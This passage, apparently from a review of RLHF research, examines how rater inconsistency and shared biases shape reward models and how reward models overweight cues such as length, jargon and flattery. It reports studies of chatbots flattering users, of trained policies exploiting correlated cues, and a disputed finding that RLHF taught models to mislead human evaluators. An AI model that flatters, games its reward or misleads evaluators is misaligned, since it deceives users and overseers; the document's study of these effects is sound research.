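Some apparent differences in taste may come from ambiguous wording in the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could be consistent, so repeating the questions would not expose the problem. Separate regressions for each rater would show that their weights differ, but not why. If the weights converge when the instructions define "helpful"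 more precisely, the raters had probably just read the word differently.

Disagreement among raters also matters more when a prompt has several correct answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would divide between the two responses in each of 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 for prompts with a single correct answer, but at 0.572 for prompts with several. The researchers then had a language model cast ten simulated votes on every training pair, and trained the reward model to separate the two responses' scores more widely when the votes were unanimous. The correlation rose to 0.626 for prompts with several correct answers and barely changed for prompts with one. The test was small, and simulated votes may not reflect how real people divide.

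### Raters who disagree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters judged some of the same comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, though with so few comparisons this rate is uncertain by about ten points either way. A rater who picks the response they generally prefer 80% of the time would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of such a rater could predict only 80% of their individual choices. Raters were less consistent when they had called a response only "slightly better", and the researchers excluded those pairs when they tested models, which makes the test less noisy but also removes the close decisions.

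Other judgments are steadier. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rescored some pairs with the responses in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point. However, one point is a large change on a five-point scale, and similarity may be easier to judge than preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for raters who had scored the same or a nearly identical exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 such comparisons (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent 56% of the time. Both figures can be right only if raters with many repeats were far more consistent than the rest, or if the median excludes raters who were never inconsistent, so 56% is a poor estimate of inconsistency across the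 whole dataset.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the text was identical both times. One rater scored the same greeting and routine offer of help 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 57% of these cases as *non-attitudes*, where the content gives no basis for an opinion. Another 32% were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Developers can discard non-attitudes, but constructed preferences still contain some information about what the rater values.

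Raters' inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the difference in scores, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

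Repeating questions costs money, and reading behavior may be a cheaper way to detect likely disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that rereading was more common among raters who agreed with one another, while going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. A pair that causes such switching may be worth showing to another rater.

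### When working conditions shift everyone's judgment

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a fault that resembles both inconsistency and shared wrong weights. Raters who spend hours reading about abuse or self-harm might begin to favor responses that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. Each rater would then contradict their earlier choices, but raters working under the same conditions would shift in the same direction, so averaging across raters would not remove the effect.

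Suppose that a fraction *f* of the choices come from raters in such a state, and that it changes their chance of choosing response A by $\delta$. If $p_0$ is the chance without any shift, the pooled chance is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the choices are affected and the shift is 15 points, the pooled figure moves by three points, no matter how many choices the developer collects. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured that correlation for people who rate AI responses.

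The audit checks whether raters' choices drift during a session, whether many raters shift at the same time, and whether shifts are larger on sensitive topics. The hypothesis is weaker if the drift disappears once the analyst controls for topic, model version and instruction changes. Its most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their total exposure to distressing content grows, but only companies with raters' work records can check this. The other predictions mostly concern the resulting chatbots, whose warmth could have many other causes. The framework includes no rater data, so the effect is still hypothetical.

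A developer could test this hypothesis by giving many raters the same pairs at the start and end of a session. Random changes in their choices would indicate ordinary inconsistency, while changes toward the same kind of response would support the hypothesis.

### Correcting the weights

When raters share a wrong weight, the developer can correct either the data or the raters. Movva and colleagues corrected the data. In Chatbot Arena, the feature for refusals often marked pairs in which one chatbot had rightly refused a toxic request and voters had preferred the one that complied. The researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Performance on the other questions did not change significantly.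 The method takes little effort, but the researchers had to read the pairs to decide that the voters were wrong, because the regression could not show it.

Developers have also tried to select and train raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an early project that gave raters written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. When screening raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI counted it against applicants if they agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time. Both methods bring the weights raters give to cues closer to the designers' weights, which helps only if the designers' weights match how well the cues predict the outcome.

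Research on judgment suggests that it helps to tell raters which cues matter. Karelaia and Hogarth compared several kinds of feedback in 163 environments where judges practiced a task. The feedback included outcome feedback (what happened in each case), cognitive feedback (how the judges had been weighting the cues) and task information (how the cues relate to the outcome). They measured learning by the change in $G R_s$, which combines matching and consistency. After controlling for the judges' starting levels and features of the task, they found that task information reliably improved learning, but found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback did. The raw gain was 0.35 with task information and 0.28 with no feedback, but the groups had started at different levels.

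Learning the outcome doesn't help because a single outcome carries very little information. In the earlier invented example, the cues explain only 40% of the variance in whether an answer solved the user's problem. A user may follow good advice about overwatering and lose the plant anyway, and a rater who learns this might wrongly conclude that the advice was bad. Task information summarizes thousands of cases, so it could show raters, for instance, that length has made no difference to users and that agreeing with users has made outcomes slightly worse. A developer needs the outcome regression to provide task information. Showing raters only a chart of their own weights would be cognitive feedback.

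The result comes from laboratory tasks with a few ready-made cues and may not fully apply to chatbot answers. Telling raters that accuracy matters most helps little if they cannot check the facts.

Apparently nobody has published a test of task information on people who rate chatbot answers. The nearest experiment is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), where participants compared short routes of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers wanted participants to follow a particular rule, such as preferring the route with the higher total or the one closer to optimal driving. Showing participants the calculated values or training them in the rule brought their choices close to it. Rewording the question worked only for some rules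 and settings.

The displayed values resemble task information because they told people what to base their choices on. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could calculate these values only because they had set the points themselves. They also measured how well participants followed a rule rather than how well participants judged an unknown outcome. In a follow-up, participants had to learn a rule and then apply it in a new setting. For one of the rules, the training had no effect, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Chatbot raters may move from a recipe to a legal question within minutes, so training that does not transfer would be of limited use to them.

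## Do reward models weight cues as their raters do?

A reward model that copies its raters well would give each cue about the same weight as they do. To test this, researchers need people and reward models to judge the same responses. The fullest such comparison is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### Five features in rewritten pairs

The experiment covered five features that language models tend to overuse: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and used RATE's double rewriting to make two versions of each answer that differed mainly in that feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions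 were about research on language technology, where a specific answer is clearly better.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored both versions, and three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between them.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed in more than 50% of pairs for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure, where models and people both nearly always chose the list. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. The chatbots deviated most from people's preferences on length and vagueness. In the sycophancy pairs, the chatbots chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

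On jargon, the reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than they would have by chance. If they had favored jargon just as often but their choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs. If they had always chosen the plainer answer, they would have disagreed in only 21%.

The researchers also correlated the features with the choices and found a mean correlation of −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The researchers describe the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences, but this ignores the signs of the correlations. On average, people chose slightly against these features and the reward models chose clearly in favor of them, which is a bigger difference than if the models had tripled a preference that people had.

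The human judgments are noisy, however. The paper counts a unanimous verdict as 100% agreement and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, although they could also call a tie, which lowers the figure. For those two features, the majority verdict on a single pair is close to arbitrary, and even a perfect model of the raters would often disagree with it. People's overall leaning against length is better established, because it rests on 89 pairs. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges for that feature were the researchers themselves. Jargon is therefore the clearest gap between the reward models and independent raters.

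### Whose preferences did the models miss?

This gap would be a failure to copy the raters only if they, or people like them, had supplied the training labels. All four reward models were trained on the second version of a collection called Skywork. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the contents of the first version.

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the preferred response |
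|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule about refusals |

Machines chose the preferred response in 83% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as human-labeled, but they set its preferences by a rule under which a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and a compliant answer wins if the prompt is harmless. The second version is slightly smaller, at about 77,000 pairs, so its proportions may differ a little. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), two of the four reward models had also learned from about 630,000 other pairs.

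Machine labeling is common in open datasets. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 mixture also rely on GPT-4-class models as judges. Machine judges may be biased too. Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They suspected a rating bias, so they subtracted a fixed amount from the small model's scores.

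Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and say humans chose the preferred responses, although ArmoRM probably made most of the choices. When only one response had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On jargon, the reward models (47.5%) were much closer to their training labels than to the recruited raters (20.9%). The models may have learned their labels fairly well, but the labels may have been a poor record of what people prefer.

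This comparison is only rough, because rewritten pairs differ from natural ones. As the researchers point out, rewriting isolates a feature and makes it more noticeable. It can also exaggerate the feature. In one of their examples, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis", and probably few answers in the training data were that stilted. Rewriting can also change a second feature. The paper's example of a vague answer is a series of labeled topics, while the specific version is continuous prose, so a reward model that scores lists highly might favor the vague answer because of its layout.

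The experiment does show that these reward models differ from the people who judged the rewritten pairs. To measure fidelity, the people or machines that supplied the training labels would have to judge the same pairs as the reward model. Polo and colleagues offer a suitable statistical model, which they designed for language models acting as judges. It treats the machine's underlying score for a response as

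$$Z_{\text{machine}} = \beta\, Z_{\text{human}} + \sum_j \gamma_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the value of cue *j*. If $\gamma_j$ is zero, the machine gives that cue no extra weight beyond what it already has in the human score. An analyst can put a confidence interval on each $\gamma_j$, and so test for overweighted cues one at a time.

### How a weak cue gains weight

A reward model can favor a cue simply because its raters do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains when raters' bias toward agreeable responses leads a reward model to score those responses higher. In that case the reward model is reproducing its raters' preference, and it would weight the cue more heavily than they do only if something else went wrong.

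*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training can give weight to a cue that plays no part in the preference. The winning response may have more of the cue on average, or the cue may correlate with something that does matter and share its predictive power. Both depend on how the developer collected the response pairs, so adding more pairs from the same source does not remove the problem. The analysis concerns direct preference optimization, whose loss function has the same form as a reward model's.

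Correlation between cues would do little harm if a reward model could perfectly detect the qualities raters care about, but completeness is harder to detect than length. Suppose raters care only about whether a recipe is complete. Suppose also that length and the reward model's estimate of completeness each correlate at 0.7 with true completeness, and that their errors are unrelated. The best weighted sum then gives the two equal weight, although the raters gave length none. Training on more recipes would reduce the weight on length only if it improved the estimate of completeness.

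Safety training may produce a more troubling mismatch. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the models placed words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that lose comparisons. A reward model can learn to mark down a group's name from raters who were only rejecting hateful answers that mentioned it.

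A reward model may weight cues differently from its raters if too few training pairs separate the cues. Pairs in which the shorter recipe is more complete are the surest way for it to learn that raters care about completeness rather than length. If differences in length and completeness are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, the shorter recipe is more complete in only 14% of pairs. A reward model that scores length alone would match the raters on the other 86%.

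Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found signs that reward models learn such exceptions by heart. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, where the labels come from people. For each dataset they trained the same small reward model 25 times on different random selections of raters, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. They then calculated

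$$\text{memorization} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

The models predicted unseen pairs well when the preferred response was longer or more complex than the other. When it was shorter or simpler, they often had to memorize the pair, getting it right only after training on it. Similarly, they generalized easily to pairs in which a compliant response beat a refusal, but had to memorize those in which the refusal won.

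The reward models also learned features of the datasets themselves. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of their performance was which of the 21 language models had written a response. The reward models' input didn't include this information, so they must have picked it up from style. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the reward models memorizing an artifact of recruitment. These raters may also have wanted something different, which the reward models failed to learn from everyone else's choices.

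The estimates for unseen pairs are rough because each comes from only five training runs, and the analysis shows associations rather than causes. The main conclusions held in a smaller repeat of the experiment with a larger model.

A reward model is built on a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, and it can keep leanings from that pretraining. In the 2025 experiment on single words, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top score to "love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its top score to "freedom". Both came from the same developer and had learned from the same preference data, so at least one of them does not exactly reproduce its labelers' preferences.

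Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings, to find out how long such differences last. They compared the scores for words about achievement, such as "success", with those for words about relationships, such as "friends". On the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

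The two reward models trained on more than 630,000 other pairs still showed a large gap, perhaps because their developers used a training method that preserves more of the original language model. Both are also among the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. But results for single words may not apply to full answers, and nobody has shown that pretraining also explains the preference for jargon or vagueness.

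### Why good agreement can hide bad weights

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs, so both sets contain the same shortcuts. If the reward model has learned to recognize a popular chatbot's style, and that chatbot also wrote responses in the test set, the shortcut raises the test score. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of raters, or on models that generate responses, that were absent from training.

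Noise in the choices makes the shortcut even harder to see. In the recipe example, suppose a rater picks the more complete recipe 80% of the time. A reward model that scores completeness perfectly will agree with 80% of the choices, and one that scores only length will agree with 71%. A developer who sees 71% could easily attribute the shortfall to noisy raters. On the pairs where the longer recipe is less complete, the completeness model would agree with 80% of the choices and the length model with 20%.

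The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement that any model can reach. For agreement with individual choices, it is the average, over all pairs, of the chance that a rater picks the more popular response. Repeating the questions gives only partial information about the ceiling, because different mixtures of easy and hard pairs can produce the same repeat rate. The ten raters in the previous section repeated 68% of their choices. That rate would imply a ceiling of 80% if every pair were equally hard, but only 68% if the raters were certain about 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest.

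Agreement with a panel's majority has a different ceiling, because a majority is less noisy than one person. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers judged each pair of AI-generated graphics, the average designer sided with the majority 74.1% of the time. A model can do better by predicting the majority consistently, but *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on these data as a probable sign that test data have leaked into training.

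When raters give scores, the ceiling on fidelity is the square root of the scores' reliability, as in the earlier example, where a reliability of 0.60 limited fidelity to 0.77. Averaging over raters raises this ceiling. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, which implies a ceiling of 0.37, but averaging about seven ratings per image raised the ceiling to 0.74. The model's correlation with the averaged ratings was 0.26, so rater noise explained only part of its poor result.

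The ceiling also falls as the things being compared become more alike. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that individual listeners agreed with a clear majority 88.7% of the time when synthetic speech had obvious flaws, but 76.4% of the time when it came from commercial systems. When the researchers randomly split each commercial pair's listeners in half, the two halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. If something similar happens with text, agreement rates will fall as chatbots improve, even if reward models copy their raters as well as before.

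A model that has a low agreement rate with raters may still be below the ceiling set by noise in their choices. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ten language models trained on the text of HH-RLHF all had an AUC below 0.74. Adding four simple measurements (length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84, so the raters' choices must have been more predictable than the first results implied.

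The matching index between reward model and raters, $G_{MH}$, compares predictions, so with enough data, noise in the choices does not limit it as it limits agreement rates. But like agreement rates, it can be high even when the reward model relies on a shortcut. In the recipe example, where the reward model uses only length, $G_{MH}$ would still be 0.9. Neither statistic can reveal the shortcut unless the sample includes enough pairs that separate the two cues.

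### Repairing the weights

One repair is to create separating pairs artificially, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, which remained the loser in the new pair. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, added some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs for the structure and jargon features, and trained the reward models further on this data.

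Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models favored it | Change in disagreement | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
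| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The increases for sycophancy and structure could be due to chance, but they also have a plausible explanation. Before the repair, the reward models favored lists about as often as people did, and favored sycophantic answers somewhat less often. The new pairs always trained the models to favor the feature less, so their preferences moved away from people's on both. Polo and colleagues warn that removing a preference people share with a reward model can make the two agree less.

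Scores on RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, barely changed. A developer who relied on that test would have missed both the original disagreement on jargon and its repair.

The right weight for a cue also depends on whether the aim is to match the raters or the outcome. In the invented example from earlier, the reward model gave length a weight of 0.6, but matching the raters would have required 0.3 and matching the outcome would have required zero.

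| Reward model's weight on length | Match with raters, $G_{MH}$ | Match with outcome, $G_{MO}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (before repair) | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 (the raters' weight) | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0 (the correct weight) | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Removing the length preference entirely makes the reward model a worse copy of its raters and a better judge of what helps users.

Moya and colleagues use *ties* instead of losing responses. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature, and each wins half the time in training. If *m* is the difference between the two scores and *d* is the difference in the feature, the push on the feature's weight is proportional to

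$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. The effect grows with the score difference and then levels off. The researchers therefore propose scoring a pool of candidate ties and training on those with the largest differences. In their tests, this reduced reliance on the feature about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. When features correlate, a badly chosen tie can increase the reliance. The method also needs someone to make pairs in which both responses really are equally good.

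Ties push a feature's weight toward zero, which is right if the feature should not matter at all. If raters care about it somewhat, as they do about lists, the reward model should be trained on their actual choices on separating pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has a small sample of such data, with 100 rewritten pairs per feature, but used it for testing.

Another approach changes the reward model's internal design. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not, and reports scores that depend less on length and sycophancy. In its tests on mathematics, the ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores. A correction that assumes every reward model favors longer answers would have made these models worse.

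Repairing one cue may also shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measure a reward model's reliance on features by least-squares weights, much like those in the reward model's regression here. They stress that the weights depend on the responses as well as on the reward model. The simplest correction subtracts the cue's contribution from the score:

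$$M' = M - b_j x_j$$

On the responses used to estimate $b_j$, the new weight on cue *j* is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, so the repair will always look successful there. On other responses, such as those a chatbot writes after training on the new reward, the weights may differ and the chatbot may exploit a correlated cue instead. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the original responses can rule this out, even if the true reward is known for all of them. None of the 30 published works on repairs that they reviewed reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been eliminated rather than moved. They recommend optimizing against the repaired reward, by selection or by training, and then checking the resulting responses for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as for correctness.

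## Do the cues predict what people want?

Comparing a reward model with its raters doesn't show whether the raters were right. To find out, a developer has to decide what outcome the ratings should track, measure it, and test how well the raters' judgments and the visible cues predict it.

### Choosing an outcome

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that splits restaurant bills. The chatbot's developer could run the program on test cases, time how long the user takes to finish the job, ask the user a month later how well the program worked, or have an experienced programmer review it. The developer could even try to find out whether relying on chatbots for such tasks leaves the user better off in the long run.

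| Outcome | Cost | Delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked correctness | Low once tests exist | Seconds | Tests cover only part of what matters |
| Task success | High | Minutes to days | The user's own skill and luck |
| Judgment with hindsight | Moderate | Days to months | The user never sees how other advice would have turned out |
| Expert judgment | High | Hours | Experts may share raters' blind spots or not know the user's purpose |
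| Long-run benefit | Very high | Months to years | Many other things affect the user's life |

Human judgments can cost much more than automated checks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid students up to $9 for each ten-minute judgment of whether a program was correct, while a computer could check the program by running about 34 tests. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward model learned from raters.) Checked correctness can also be a human judgment made under better conditions. In the same study's reading task, three to five people with no time limit supplied the "correct" answers.

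Ordinary raters may know things about their own questions that experts don't. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had put their own questions to chatbots with web search. On a sample of 100 votes, three experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers do not treat the disagreements as mistakes, because only the user knew what the question was for.

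Raters can look good or bad depending on which outcome is chosen. In the earlier invented example, agreeing with users had a weight of −0.2 on whether an answer solved their problem. If the developer instead used satisfaction at the end of the chat as the outcome, that weight might be +0.2. The match between raters and outcome, $G_{HO}$, would then rise from 0.49 to 0.81, although the raters had not changed.

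### Can a rater be wrong?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they provide information about something independent of the designers, which may be a fact or the views of a community. Under *authority*, they decide the matter, much as a legislature does, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if it doesn't reflect any independent truth.

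| Raters' role | Outcome | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' verdict | Judging differently from the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Getting the fact wrong |
| Evidence about a community | The range of views in it | Misjudging other people's views, or an unrepresentative panel |
| Authority | The panel's own decision | Nothing |

If the panel's choices are authoritative, the outcome *O* is the same variable as the judgments *H*. Then $G_{HO}$ and $C_{HO}$ are both 1, $R_O$ equals $R_H$, and the lens model equation becomes

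$$r_{HO} = R_H^2 + (1 - R_H^2) = 1$$

If raters' choices define what a good response is, raters who reward flattery cannot be weighting it wrongly. The reward model's achievement, $r_{MO}$, is then identical to its fidelity, $r_{MH}$, so the only possible fault is that the model copies the raters badly. A low $R_O$ means only that the analyst's cues fail to capture the raters' reasons, not that the raters lack information.

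According to the paper, a panel has this kind of authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and, probably, only if the designers consent to being bound by it. Raters whom a company has screened for agreement with its own researchers are not a representative sample, so they fit the extension model better. The paper also recommends separating the dimensions of a response and choosing a role for each. A representative panel might have the authority to decide how blunt a chatbot should be about a user's business plan, but not to settle factual questions such as when the last train leaves.

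People can also have authority over their own preferences and still make mistakes, if their later judgment is the one that counts. For example, a customer might love a chatbot's advice about which television to buy, then return the television a week later. If her later judgment is taken as the outcome, her first rating can be counted as a mistake without treating an expert as a better judge of what she wants.

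### Length, citations and flattery

Several studies have measured approval together with something that might serve as an outcome. Some of them concern a single cue.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and on benchmark questions with answers that a program can check. For comparison, they included a rule that always picks the longer response. This rule picked the voters' favorite 59.8% of the time on difficult Arena prompts, but picked the correct response 46% of the time on the benchmarks. Assuming normal distributions, these rates correspond to correlations of about 0.30 between length and votes (length's cue utilization) and −0.13 between length and correctness (its ecological validity).

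The 46% is an average over five benchmarks. On four of them, the rule did about as well as guessing (48% to 52%), but on the fifth, a set of programming problems, it was right only 31% of the time. The two correlations also come from different prompts. Arena users ask many open-ended questions, for which a longer answer may be more useful, so the figures don't prove that voters misuse length on their own questions.

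On the same benchmark, a reward model's agreement with raters can differ from its accuracy. The reward model OffsetBias agreed with voters on 59.1% of the difficult prompts, slightly less often than the length rule did, but it had the second-highest accuracy of nine reward models on the checkable questions. The two scores correlate at about 0.73 across all nine models but at about −0.28 without the best and worst models, so nine models are too few to establish a general relationship.

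Miroyan and colleagues tested whether citations predict users' votes. In about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each response into claims and check whether the cited web page supported each one. They then added the counts of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect.

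These weights measure only cue utilization, because the study did not check whether the answers were correct. But an irrelevant citation is poor evidence for the claim it accompanies, so rewarding it almost as much as a supporting one looks like a mistake. The evidence that users treat the two alike is weaker than it seems, since 800 conversations may be too few to reveal a moderate difference. The analysis is also correlational, so users may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

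An experiment can show how one cue affects both approval and an outcome. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows the effects of sycophancy, measured on seven-point scales.

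| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

If the outcome is willingness to make amends, flattery raises approval but worsens the outcome, as in the invented example. These are causal effects, not regression weights, because participants received one kind of response or the other at random.

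The outcome is the most debatable part of these experiments. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the person to be at fault, which suggests that an apology was due. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The scales also measure what people intended immediately after the chat, not what they later did. Because there was no neutral condition, the results may partly reflect the effect of criticism as well as flattery.

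How people react to flattery probably changes slowly, but how much chatbots flatter changes with each generation of models. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed belief in a factual claim moves toward the user's. Among current flagship models, the average in conversation ranged from almost no movement for Claude Fable 5 to 28% of the way for GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task that rested on a doubtful claim, the range was 17% to 70%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the first concerns endorsement of people's conduct and the second concerns agreement about facts. But they suggest that how much flattery matters as a cue will depend heavily on which models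 wrote the responses.

### How accurate are the judgments as a whole?

Other studies come closer to measuring raters' achievement. In a study by Wen and colleagues, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Their achievement, the correlation between their judgments and actual correctness, was 0.49. The correlation between different students' judgments was 0.63. In place of a trained reward model, the researchers used a simple rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. The rule's fidelity, its correlation with the students' judgments, was 0.59.

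If 63% of the variance in judgments is shared between students, even a very large panel would have an achievement of only 0.49 / √0.63, or 0.62. The remaining shortfall comes from something the students had in common. The easy-test rule predicted their judgments better than actual correctness did, which suggests that they were largely judging whether a program could pass a few simple tests. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 such tests per program.

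The reading task was harder. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). On one set of answers they were wrong 42.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the answers were correct and the freelancers judged half to be correct, that error rate corresponds to an achievement of only about 0.14.

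These figures come from before the language models were trained with reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the error rate rose to 58.5% for this reading task and from 31.3% to 45.7% for programs, while the answers became barely more correct. Wen and colleagues conclude that the training taught the models to mislead people.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this conclusion in their 2026 conference paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that roughly 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no story, so it could reward arguments only for their plausibility. When they switched to a newer language model and gave both it and the reward model the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

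The replication covered only one of the two reading setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Its result casts serious doubt on the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but it does not show that people can reliably check such answers in three minutes. The measured achievement of 0.49 for programs also still stands, though it comes from ten students judging the output of a small, now outdated model.

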